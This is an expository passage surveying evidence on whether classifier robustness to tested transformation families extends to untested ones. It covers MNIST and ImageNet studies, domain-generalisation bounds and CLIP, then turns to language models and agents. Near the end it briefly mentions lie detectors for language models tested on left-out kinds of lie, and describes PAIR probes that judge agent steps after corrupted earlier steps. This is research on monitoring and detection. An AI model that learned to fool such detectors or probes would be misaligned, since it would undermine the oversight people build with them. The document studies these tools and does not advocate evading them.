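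In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by L∞ attacks. Their best network classified 74% of the attacked images correctly. They showed people some of the images it misclassified, and estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. These invalid images account for about 10 of the network's 26 points of error, and the other 16 are the network's own mistakes. The study was small, and the estimate applies to attacks on one network. But it implies that a network scoring 100% on this test would have to give the original label to images that people now see as something else.

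### Excessive invariance

A model is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the right answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of numbers and can recover the image exactly from them. The network chooses its answer using only some of these numbers, one score per class, and the rest have no effect on it.

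The researchers took the class scores from one image and the rest of the network's output from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of images, both on MNIST and with all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. (Only the class scores stay fixed, although the paper describes the hidden activations as unchanged.) The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A similar attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 also worked, although the scores matched only approximately.

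These images are artificial, so they don't show how often excessive invariance matters in practice. Jacobsen and colleagues' second experiment is closer to an ordinary test. They added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit, and left it out of the test images. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. In another version, the clue was a background texture, which they paired with digits at random in the test images. The error rate was then 87.8%, nearly as bad as guessing. The networks had learned to use the clue and largely ignore the digit.

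The researchers attribute this to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using all the relevant information. They added a penalty for leaving class information in the unused numbers, which lowered the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% with the missing pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with the textures. The paper's headline improvements, about 38 and 28 points, are larger because the paper compares the new method with the ResNet, which has a different architecture.

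### How resisting small changes can make this worse

Adversarial training trains a model to give the same answer for every change to an input up to a set size. This is harmful if some of those changes alter the correct label, and the size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it does. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original. The noise was imperceptible, but any L2 limit large enough to allow it also allows the pineapple.

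To measure the harm, they made small changes to MNIST digits that turned them into other digits. For each digit, a program searched the training images of other classes for the most similar one, allowing slight rotations and shifts. The program then altered the digit to resemble that image. One version changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 out of 784 on average in the successful cases. Two others could change every pixel, one by at most 0.3 and the other by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

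Forty people labelled these images, mixed with unaltered digits. The alterations changed the human label for 55, 21 and 37 of the 100 images of each kind. The table gives the percentage of those images on which each network's label matched the new human label. Binary-ABS is a defence that first reduces images to pure black and white.

| Change to the digit | Ordinary network | L∞-trained | L2-trained | Binary-ABS |
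|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80 | 56 | 27 | 47 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 33 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 51 | 16 | 19 | 8 |

The ordinary network was best in every row, but its results need some caution. The second row covers only about 21 images. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives the ordinary network 54% and 0% in the first two rows. By those figures, the L∞-trained network did no worse than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence with a series of networks trained with gradually larger budgets. The larger the budget, the less often the networks agreed with people about the altered digits.

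The earlier version also explains how a network can lose sensitivity without losing ordinary accuracy. Suppose it turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying the image. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects normal digits and cancels most small changes. But faint strokes with a brightness of 0.4 can turn a 1 into a 4 for a person. The threshold deletes those strokes, so the network classifies the same 1 as before.

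A network can be provably robust and still ignore changes that alter the correct label. Researchers proved that one network would keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, so it counted the original label as right even when the change had turned the digit into a different one. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. People had changed their answer on 37 of these images, so a network that never changed its answer would also have agreed with them 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

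When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often. Those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Measuring both kinds of error

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested whether one MNIST network could learn to ignore small attacks and still respond to changes that alter a digit's correct label. They tested the first ability on 100 attacked digits and the second on 100 hand-altered digits from the earlier study. The table gives accuracy in percent.

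| Training | Ordinary digits | Attacked, label unchanged | Altered, label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial plus label-changing examples | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Adversarial training clearly made the network less responsive to changes that alter an image's correct label. Adding 500 label-changing examples to the training set recovered about 13 points of this responsiveness but reduced resistance to attacks by about 10 points. With only 100 test images, the 13-point gain is barely larger than chance could explain.

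People had to label those 500 examples. When the researchers instead retrained the ordinary network with labels from the program that made the examples, its accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%.

In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (November 2026), Dong and Qin avoided human labels by training neural networks on a problem with provable answers, finding minimum spanning trees. If towns can be joined by cables of different costs, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. The neural network decides whether each cable belongs to that set.

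The first of three changes to the input attaches a new group of towns through a single cable. This never affects the decisions about the original cables, because it creates no new route between the original towns. The second change attaches the group through two cables, which creates such a route. If two towns had a direct cable costing 8, and the new route consists of cables costing 0.5, 3 and 0.5, the direct cable is no longer needed. The third change makes an unused cable cheap enough to replace one in the tree, without adding any towns.

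Dong and Qin then trained a graph transformer, in three different ways, to give the same answers before and after single-cable attachments. With 16 original and 16 added towns, the results were:

| | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an answer when none should change | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Responded to a two-cable attachment | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Responded to a cheaper cable | about 99.5% | about 99.5% |

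Accuracy on unchanged inputs stayed essentially the same. A researcher who checked only accuracy and the first row would have concluded that the training worked and did no harm, and the third row would have supported that conclusion. But the network had become less responsive to added towns in general, including those that mattered. This loss appeared only with a control that adds towns, as the training examples did.

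The two attachments are not perfectly matched. The connecting cables were cheaper in the two-cable version, and the researchers kept only cases where an answer changed. This doesn't explain the drop, though, because they used the same kind of test before and after training.

Dong and Qin also avoided the trade-off by splitting each input into groups of parts that can affect one another and running the conventionally trained network on each group separately. This removed every observed error of the first kind and preserved accuracy and both responses. The method requires knowing in advance which parts of the input matter to each answer, which is possible for spanning trees but much harder for photographs.

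### Controls for the digit test

A digit network could likewise improve on an unseen family of transformations by becoming less sensitive to strokes in general. Researchers can check for this by testing label-changing edits as well as label-preserving ones, and comparing each result with the untransformed reference.

For a network trained on rotation and tested on dilation, one control could add ink to a 3 until both openings close and people read it as an 8. The edit should change about as many pixels as the dilation does. If rotation training improves accuracy on dilated digits but also makes the network more likely to call these altered digits 3s, some of the improvement may come from the network becoming less sensitive to changes in the image. Dong and Qin's results suggest adding a second control that resembles the training transformation, such as a 6 turned upside down, which should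 now be read as a 9. Upside-down digits are unfamiliar to both the rotation-trained network and the one it is compared with, so only the difference between their results is informative.

MNIST-DIL has no label-changing images, so its results don't show whether the split network became less sensitive to differences between digits. The network's high accuracy at the trained angles makes a large loss of sensitivity less likely. But the graph transformer's accuracy also held up while its response to two-cable attachments fell by 19 to 32 points.

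## What does a good score say about changes nobody has tested?

A good score on a family of changes left out of training is useful evidence about similar changes and weak evidence about the rest. Mathematical guarantees exist, but each depends on an assumption about the untested changes that is hard to check before those changes occur. Image classifiers that handled synthetic corruptions well were often no more robust than others on newly collected photographs, although they did better on blurry photographs and on drawings and paintings of familiar objects.

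### What a pass or a failure shows

If a network trained on rotated digits can also read thickened ones, a kind of change missing from its training data, that is evidence that it learned something more general, because memorising rotated digits can't help it read thickened ones. Accuracy on new rotated digits isn't evidence of this, because a network that had only memorised what rotated digits look like might do just as well.

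A failure is also informative if people or a matched reference can still recognize the transformed images. It shows that the network's robustness was specific to what it trained on. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim of general robustness, as with the network that mastered uniform noise but performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a network can pass one test without being robust in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network in ten is generally robust and passes 95% of fair tests, while the others pass half of them because the test family resembles their training. The probability that a network is generally robust then rises from 10% to 17% after one pass, but falls to 1% after one failure. Three passes would raise it to 43% if the tests were independent. Tests on shot noise, impulse noise and speckle noise are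 not independent, so passing all three is only slightly stronger evidence than passing one.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

No number of passes is enough on its own. Suppose a classifier f correctly reads rotated, blurred and noisy digits. Now define f′ as a classifier that gives the same answers as f on every image those three families can produce, and a wrong answer on every other image. The argument against inferring general robustness is then short:

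1. Scores on a finite set of families depend only on the answers to images from those families.
2. For any classifier that passes, another one gives the same answers on those images and wrong answers on a new family.
3. The scores are the same for both, so they can't show which of the two a researcher has trained.
4. Any conclusion about the new family therefore needs an assumption that the scores don't supply.

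Adding dilation to the tests would show that f′ fails, but some other classifier would agree with f on all four families and fail on a fifth family.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, make the same point about medical diagnosis. They want to use data from large hospitals to build a classifier for rural clinics that have no data. Each hospital's data rule out classifiers that make too many errors at that hospital. Without an assumption linking hospitals to clinics, the data give no reason to prefer one remaining classifier to another. If all the hospitals have identical patients, for example, data from a hundred hospitals are no more informative about an unusual clinic than data from one.

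They prove a weaker guarantee instead. Their method finds a classifier that does at most slightly worse at the new clinic than the worst of the remaining classifiers. If f′ is among those, the guarantee permits an error rate near 100%. In the worst case, labelled patients from the clinic don't reduce the amount of hospital data needed until there are enough of them to train a classifier without the hospital data.

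The classifier f′ is contrived. Training doesn't pick at random from all the classifiers that fit the data, and no ordinary method would produce one built to fail everywhere else. But less extreme pairs do occur. Patch Gaussian and AugMix, for example, did equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept much more of its gain on dissimilar corruptions. The ImageNet-C scores alone gave no reason to choose AugMix for a new corruption. In many cases, training may well tend to find classifiers that keep working on untested changes, but that is an assumption and needs its own evidence.

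### Does it help if the causes stay the same?

A natural assumption is that the label has the same causes in every family. For example, a writer's decision to write a 3 determines the shape, and the pen determines the stroke width. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that the label depends on certain causal factors in the same way in every environment. It proves that a classifier that extracts exactly those factors, and gives the best answer for each value of them, is then the best possible in every environment.

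This assumption is reasonable for transformations that preserve the label. Thickening the strokes of a 3 doesn't change which digit the writer meant. But the assumption only establishes that a good classifier exists. To conclude anything about a particular network, we would also need to know that it extracts the right factors, including from images unlike any in its training set. For example, the DSF network's representation contained no detectable trace of the trained angles, but the network still misclassified many digits at new angles.

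### Does it help if the two families are close?

Another assumption is that the training and test families are similar. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turned this into a bound that later work on adapting to new data often builds on. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

```
error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ
```

Here S is the training distribution and T the test distribution. The bound covers every classifier in some fixed set H, such as all the settings of one network, on a task with two possible answers. λ is the lowest total error, on S plus T, that any single classifier in H can reach. The distance d depends on how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree:

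```
d(S, T) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of
          | P_S(h and h′ disagree) − P_T(h and h′ disagree) |
```

For example, if the training error is 3%, the distance is 0.2 and λ is 4%, the test error can be at most 3 + 10 + 4 = 17%.

The classifiers f and f′ agree on every training image and disagree on every image from the new family, so if H contains both, the distance d is 2 and the bound exceeds 100%. Large networks are flexible enough that H probably contains such pairs. The bound is therefore informative only for much more restricted sets of classifiers.

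The sampling term makes this worse. It grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled images from each distribution, the term alone is about 0.57 at 95% confidence, and a modern network has a far higher VC dimension.

The bound also requires information that nobody has about an unforeseen change. Estimating d takes unlabelled examples of the test family, and λ depends on their labels. A hospital, for example, can estimate d for a new scanner only after collecting scans from it.

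It might seem that λ could be dropped when the correct label for each input never changes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show with a simple example that it can't. Take twelve points on a line:

```
position   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
label      1  0  1  0  1  0  1  0  1  0  1  0
```

The odd positions are the training set and the even positions are the test set. Each classifier in H cuts the line at one place and outputs 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right. Every training point has the label 0, so a classifier that makes no training errors must cut the line to the left of all of them, and it gets nearly every test point wrong.

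Each position has a single correct label, and the two sets are spread along the line almost identically, since any stretch contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. As points are added, the distance between the sets approaches zero while the test error approaches 100%. The error is high because no classifier in H does well on both sets, which also makes λ large. The paper proves that, without labelled test examples, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed just because the labelling rule is fixed and the distance is small. The same is true when the labelling rule is fixed and λ is small.

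### Does it help if the families come from one population?

Opinion polls work because a random sample resembles the population it came from. If transformation families were also random draws from some population, the ones tested would be informative about the ones not tested. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work out what follows. Their learner receives data from n randomly drawn domains, which here would be families, and chooses the classifier whose worst error over those domains is lowest. They assume that at least one available classifier does reasonably well on every domain in the population. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the chosen classifier's error exceeds a set threshold is at most of order

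```
(D · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n
```

D is the size of the largest group of domains such that, for every subset of the group, some available classifier does well on that subset and badly on the rest. If a network could learn to handle any subset of fifteen corruptions while failing on the others, D would be at least fifteen, and the guarantee would need many more than fifteen corruptions. The researchers also proved that no learner can do much better in general.

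Their learner minimises the worst error because a low average can hide complete failures. In one of their examples, one classifier has an error of 30% on every domain, while another has 0% on half of the domains and 50% on the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data would choose the second, since its average error is 25%.

A simpler calculation applies to a model that is already trained. If the model fails on a share p of all transformation families, its chance of passing n randomly drawn ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Passing all fifteen families tested shows only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 18%, so the model might still fail on more than one family in six. After a single pass, the upper limit on p is 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes without a failure.

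Even these figures are too optimistic for existing benchmarks, because researchers choose families of changes that they have thought of and can easily simulate, rather than drawing them at random. The fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups, and if each group counted as only one draw, the limit after a perfect record would be about 53%. There is also no agreed population to draw from, and an attacker will look for the families on which the model fails. Still, the assumption of random draws comes closest to how people reason from benchmarks, and it suggests that benchmarks would be better if they tested many families that have little in common.

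### A bound for unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives the bound that applies most directly to new families. It limits how much worse a model can do against a new attack than against the one it trained on.

Split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into scores for the classes. Let S(x) be all the versions of an image x that the training attack can produce, and T(x) all the versions that the test attack can produce. Both include x itself, and T(x) must include everything in S(x). L_S and L_T are the model's average losses on the worst version of each image, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. The variation of h over a family N is

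```
V(h, N) = average over x of
          [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]
```

It is zero if the features never change within the family. The bound is

```
L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)
```

where σ limits how fast the scores can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. The proof is short. L_S is at least the loss on the unaltered images, because they belong to the training family. Going from an unaltered image to its worst version in T(x) moves the features, on average, by at most V(h, T), so the average loss can rise by at most ρσ times that amount.

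Measuring V(h, T) takes examples of the test attack, which is the thing nobody has. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, an increasing function s that starts from s(0) = 0 and satisfies

```
V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))   for every feature extractor h that training could produce
```

The right-hand side involves only the training attack. If s(v) = 3v, ρσ = 1 and the variation over the training attack is 0.1, then the loss against the test attack can be at most 0.3 higher.

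The expansion function s now contains everything we need to know about the test family. It exists only if every feature extractor that completely ignores the training family also ignores the test family. Rotation and stroke width don't meet this condition, because a network that first turns every digit upright could have zero variation under rotation and still respond to thickness, which would violate s(0) = 0. To fit the bound, T would have to be rotation and dilation together. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for attacks bounded in norms such as L∞ and L2 if the features are a well-behaved linear function of the image. They say it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks, and that the bound may be too loose to predict the actual loss.

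Across 315 saved versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the variation over a larger L∞ or L2 attack stayed below a fixed, fairly small multiple of the variation over the training attack. This is some evidence for an expansion function, but the networks and attacks were similar, and an expansion function has to hold for every network that training could produce.

The bound also led to a training method that adds a penalty on V(h, S) to adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network also classifies it correctly under the training attack.

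| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | With pixel shifts | With all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

Neither network had trained on pixel shifts, so the rise from 0.8% to 34.4% is real transfer. Accuracy on the training attack hardly changed, so it would have been a poor guide to this gain. But the penalty lowered clean accuracy by up to 10 points and didn't help against every attack. For the L∞-trained network, accuracy against an added L2 attack fell from 24.9% to 24.4%. With all the attacks together, even the better networks failed on more than 87% of images.

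### From simulated corruptions to new photographs

Theory can't settle how far a good score extends, so we have to look at how robust models performed on changes that nobody designed. Taori and colleagues ran the largest such test, in the same paper whose training experiments found that robustness was mostly specific to the corruptions used in training. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions, several adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts (differences that come from how the data were collected, not from synthetic changes).

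Four of the seven were new collections of pictures, including ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. Two more tested whether a model's answers stayed correct across neighbouring video frames. The seventh consisted of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

More accurate models tend to do better on everything, so Taori and colleagues corrected for ordinary accuracy. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, and fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. (The line is straight once each accuracy p is replaced by log(p/(1 − p)).) A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

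```
effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test
                     − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test
```

In an invented example, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Typical models with A's ordinary accuracy score 70% on the shifted test, and those with B's score 82%. A's effective robustness is therefore +5 points and B's is −6, although B is more accurate on both tests.

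After this correction, robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

Accuracy on some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on new collections better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur were not much more robust on those collections. A benchmark can therefore be a fair indicator of robustness even when training on it helps little.

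Adversarial training gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two tests with neighbouring video frames. But it also made them worse classifiers. On the shifted frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without adversarial training, and this accuracy matters more to anyone choosing a model to use.

Only training on much more varied data improved robustness on several natural shifts, and even this did not always work. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on new collections, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.2 points.

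The low correlations should be interpreted with care, because ImageNetV2 left little for a corruption score to predict. Ordinary accuracy explained almost all the differences between standard models, and even the best models were only a point or two above the line. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can move an accuracy by nearly a point. ImageNetV2 also consists of clear, ordinary photographs, so a model that copes well with noise has no obvious advantage on it. The result is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but weaker evidence about natural shifts that look more like corruptions.

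### Where augmentation did help

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested other natural shifts and disagreed with the broader conclusion. They collected 30,000 drawings, paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They also trained networks on photographs of shop fronts from the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on ones from France. The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50s. DeepAugment, which they also introduced, distorts training images by passing them through a second network with altered internals.

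| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on renditions by almost 11 points but left the error on ordinary photographs about the same, so better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for these models on the renditions. Both groups therefore agree that a synthetic method can improve robustness to a natural shift.

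Augmentation clearly failed on the French shop fronts. Errors roughly doubled whatever the training, and the best augmentation recovered about one point. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French buildings and shop signs look different, and none of the augmentations changes architecture. Augmentation brought small gains on photographs of clothing that differed in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the item was hidden, but these mostly matched the gains on the ordinary test.

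They also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, which they consider strong support for synthetic benchmarks. The result does support using simulated blur in place of real blur. But ImageNet-C already includes four kinds of blur, so real blur is a natural version of a change that was already tested, and the result is little evidence about changes nobody has tested.

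The renditions are better evidence, because no corruption in ImageNet-C turns a photograph into a drawing. Like the augmentations, they alter texture. This matches the pattern found between corruptions, where transfer was good if two families disturbed the same kind of information in an image and poor otherwise. The results from both groups are consistent with robustness to synthetic changes extending to natural changes in texture and fine detail, but not to changes in what the picture contains. The robot that learned to cope without corrupted depth images, and then walked past real pillars, is a similar success with a disturbance close to the simulated ones.

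A more recent study reports much higher correlations. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They compared each model's performance on the fifteen standard corruptions with its performance on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.76 overall, but it varied a lot by condition:

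| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name is not a reliable guide to what it represents.

The overall correlation of 0.76 doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.24. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, and a model that is better at labelling streets will usually do better in both real and simulated snow. Some of the 0.76 must reflect this, but we can't tell how much without correcting for performance on clean images. Bad weather also resembles a corruption much more than a new set of clear photographs does. For someone choosing between existing models for a car, the raw correlation may be all that matters, but it doesn't show that making a model more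 robust to simulated snow would improve it in real snow.

### Has the picture changed for large pretrained models?

Most of the models that Taori and colleagues tested were trained only on ImageNet. Recent models are trained on far larger collections from the web, and the evidence about them is more scattered. The studies below don't recalculate the 2020 correlation with its correction for ordinary accuracy, so they can't show whether the correlation has risen.

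Several papers suggest that the gap between artificial and natural tests remains. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models did well on datasets with controlled shifts but were often less effective on real-world ones. *Uniformity First* (2025) found the opposite failure in methods that adjust CLIP during testing using only unlabelled images. Methods designed for natural shifts handled those shifts well but made CLIP worse on corrupted images.

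*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), by contrast, is evidence that a good score can carry over to untested changes. Its method for adjusting CLIP was evaluated on synthetic corruptions, but it also had the best accuracy of the methods compared on four natural shifts, including ImageNetV2 and the renditions. It beat the strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The paper concludes that the method's robustness extends beyond synthetic corruptions. That may be right, but such small leads in raw accuracy could also come from a slightly better classifier.

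Pretrained models also lose less accuracy on some tests, though the reason is unclear. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures how accuracy changes as a nuisance shift becomes stronger. The table compares ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, with versions of CLIP.

| Model | No shift | Strongest shift | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large transformer | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| CLIP, base transformer | 87% | 81% | 6 |
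| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 81% | 67% | 14 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 93% | 80% | 12–13 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 92% | 77% | 15 |

The two CLIP transformers started well behind ConvNeXt and finished ahead. But the CLIP ResNet-50 lost about as much as the ConvNeXts, so pretraining on captioned web pictures doesn't fully explain the transformers' smaller losses. The architecture seems to matter too.

All such results are harder to interpret because models may have seen the test changes during pretraining. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many examples of them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that training data may also include the visual styles that standard tests treat as new. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) still finds vision-language models highly sensitive to changes that move or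 resample pixels. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet rigorously evaluated how CLIP and its robustness-trained variants handle naturally difficult images, especially in tasks other than classification.

A proper update would also need a new baseline, because ordinary accuracy may no longer predict as much as it did in 2020. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compares two published sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but for some architectures the older weights did better when the researchers reused the network's features to recognise new classes. Measurements of how each class's images were spread out in the network's features predicted which weights would do better on new classes more reliably than ImageNet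 accuracy did. New classes are a different problem from new transformations, but the result suggests that a line fitted to older models may not hold for newer ones.

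## Does the same design work for language models and agents?

Researchers can run the same kind of test on language models and agents, for example by training a lie detector on some kinds of lie and testing it on another. Some detectors do almost as well on the left-out kind as on the kinds they were trained on, while others do little better than guessing. Performance drops least in studies that made all their kinds of example in the same way, so those kinds may be more alike than they seem.

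### What counts as a family

For text, a family might be typing errors, paraphrases or a dialect. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) groups changes to programming requests into three levels. Character-level changes include typos and swapped letters, word-level changes include synonyms, and sentence-level changes include translating a request into another language and back.

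An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine. For an agent, a family might be one kind of error in its record of actions. *PALADIN* (2025) uses seven classes of tool error, and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes tools that return an error message from tools that return nothing. An agent that has learned to react to error messages may not notice an empty result. For safety classifiers, families can be kinds of harmful request or kinds of deception.

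Some of these families have a natural scale of severity, such as the rate of typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 40% lowered the scores of instruction-tuned Gemma models on maths problems from around 48 to 33. But there is no obvious scale for translating a request into another language and back, or for misreading a tool's output.

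Changing the same percentage of words in every family of transformations doesn't make the families comparable. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, misspelled, deleted or replaced 25% of the words in an instruction. A reader can usually understand an instruction with a quarter of its words misspelled, but deleting a quarter can remove the request itself. In one of their examples, replacing words turned a request for a "shorter" version of a paragraph into a request for a "new" one. That changes the right answer, so a model shouldn't ignore the replacement.

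The families are also harder to tell apart than rotation and dilation. For example, an agent that misreads a tool's output has also made a reasoning error. Pretraining data also contains typos, paraphrases and dialects, so these are rarely new to language models.

### New wordings of a task

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models on 48 datasets with several wordings of each instruction, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Training on varied wordings helped the smaller models most. The smallest Llama model's score with the worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363, on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the reference answer. The gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40 to 57% of performance.

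They also tried a penalty for giving different answers to different wordings. On validation data from the training tasks, it made the two Llama models more consistent than any other method. But on the new tasks, the smaller Llama model was the least consistent of all the models trained on several wordings. The digit networks had a similar problem with new angles.

This test used new tasks but similar kinds of rewording, so it didn't leave out a family of text changes. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) left out particular prompt formats and found that training on more of the others generally helped. Liu and colleagues tested each model trained on a single perturbation only against perturbations from the same level, so a model trained on typos might face swapped letters but not synonyms. The spam filter described earlier had a harder test because it also faced kinds of trick absent from its training.

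### Errors in an agent's record

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-family-out test on agents. The researchers wanted a low-compute way to judge whether a step is correct, because reinforcement learning for an agent is easier if every step earns its own reward. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers.

A probe can use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. Such probes worked well when all the earlier steps were correct, but much less well when one was wrong, because they mostly measured whether a step fitted the record so far. Suppose a tool returns a price of $500 and the agent writes down $50. A next step that uses $50 fits the record, while one that corrects the mistake doesn't. On a test set built from such conflicts, hidden-state probes did no better than chance. A probe on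 attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of text draws on earlier pieces, did well above chance, although it was weaker when all the earlier steps were correct.

PAIR combines the two signals:

```
s1 = σ(w1 · h + b1)
s2 = σ(w2 · [a, s1] + b2)
```

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the step, a is a list of attention statistics, and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The weights w and b are learned. The hidden-state probe gives s1, and a correction component uses attention to turn it into the final score, s2. The correction component trains on a mixture of clean records and contaminated ones, which have an error in an earlier step.

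To contaminate a record, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrite one earlier step in one of four ways:

- Reasoning error: the step contains a flawed but plausible inference.
- Tool misuse: it calls the wrong tool, or the right tool with wrong inputs.
- Observation misinterpretation: it draws a conclusion that contradicts the tool's output.
- Stale memory: it relies on information that later evidence has overturned.

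They trained the correction on three types and tested it on the fourth, then trained it on two and tested it on the other two. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two correct steps score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect steps score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct step scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

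| Left out of training | AUROC, trained on all four | AUROC, left out | Drop | Incorrect steps in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
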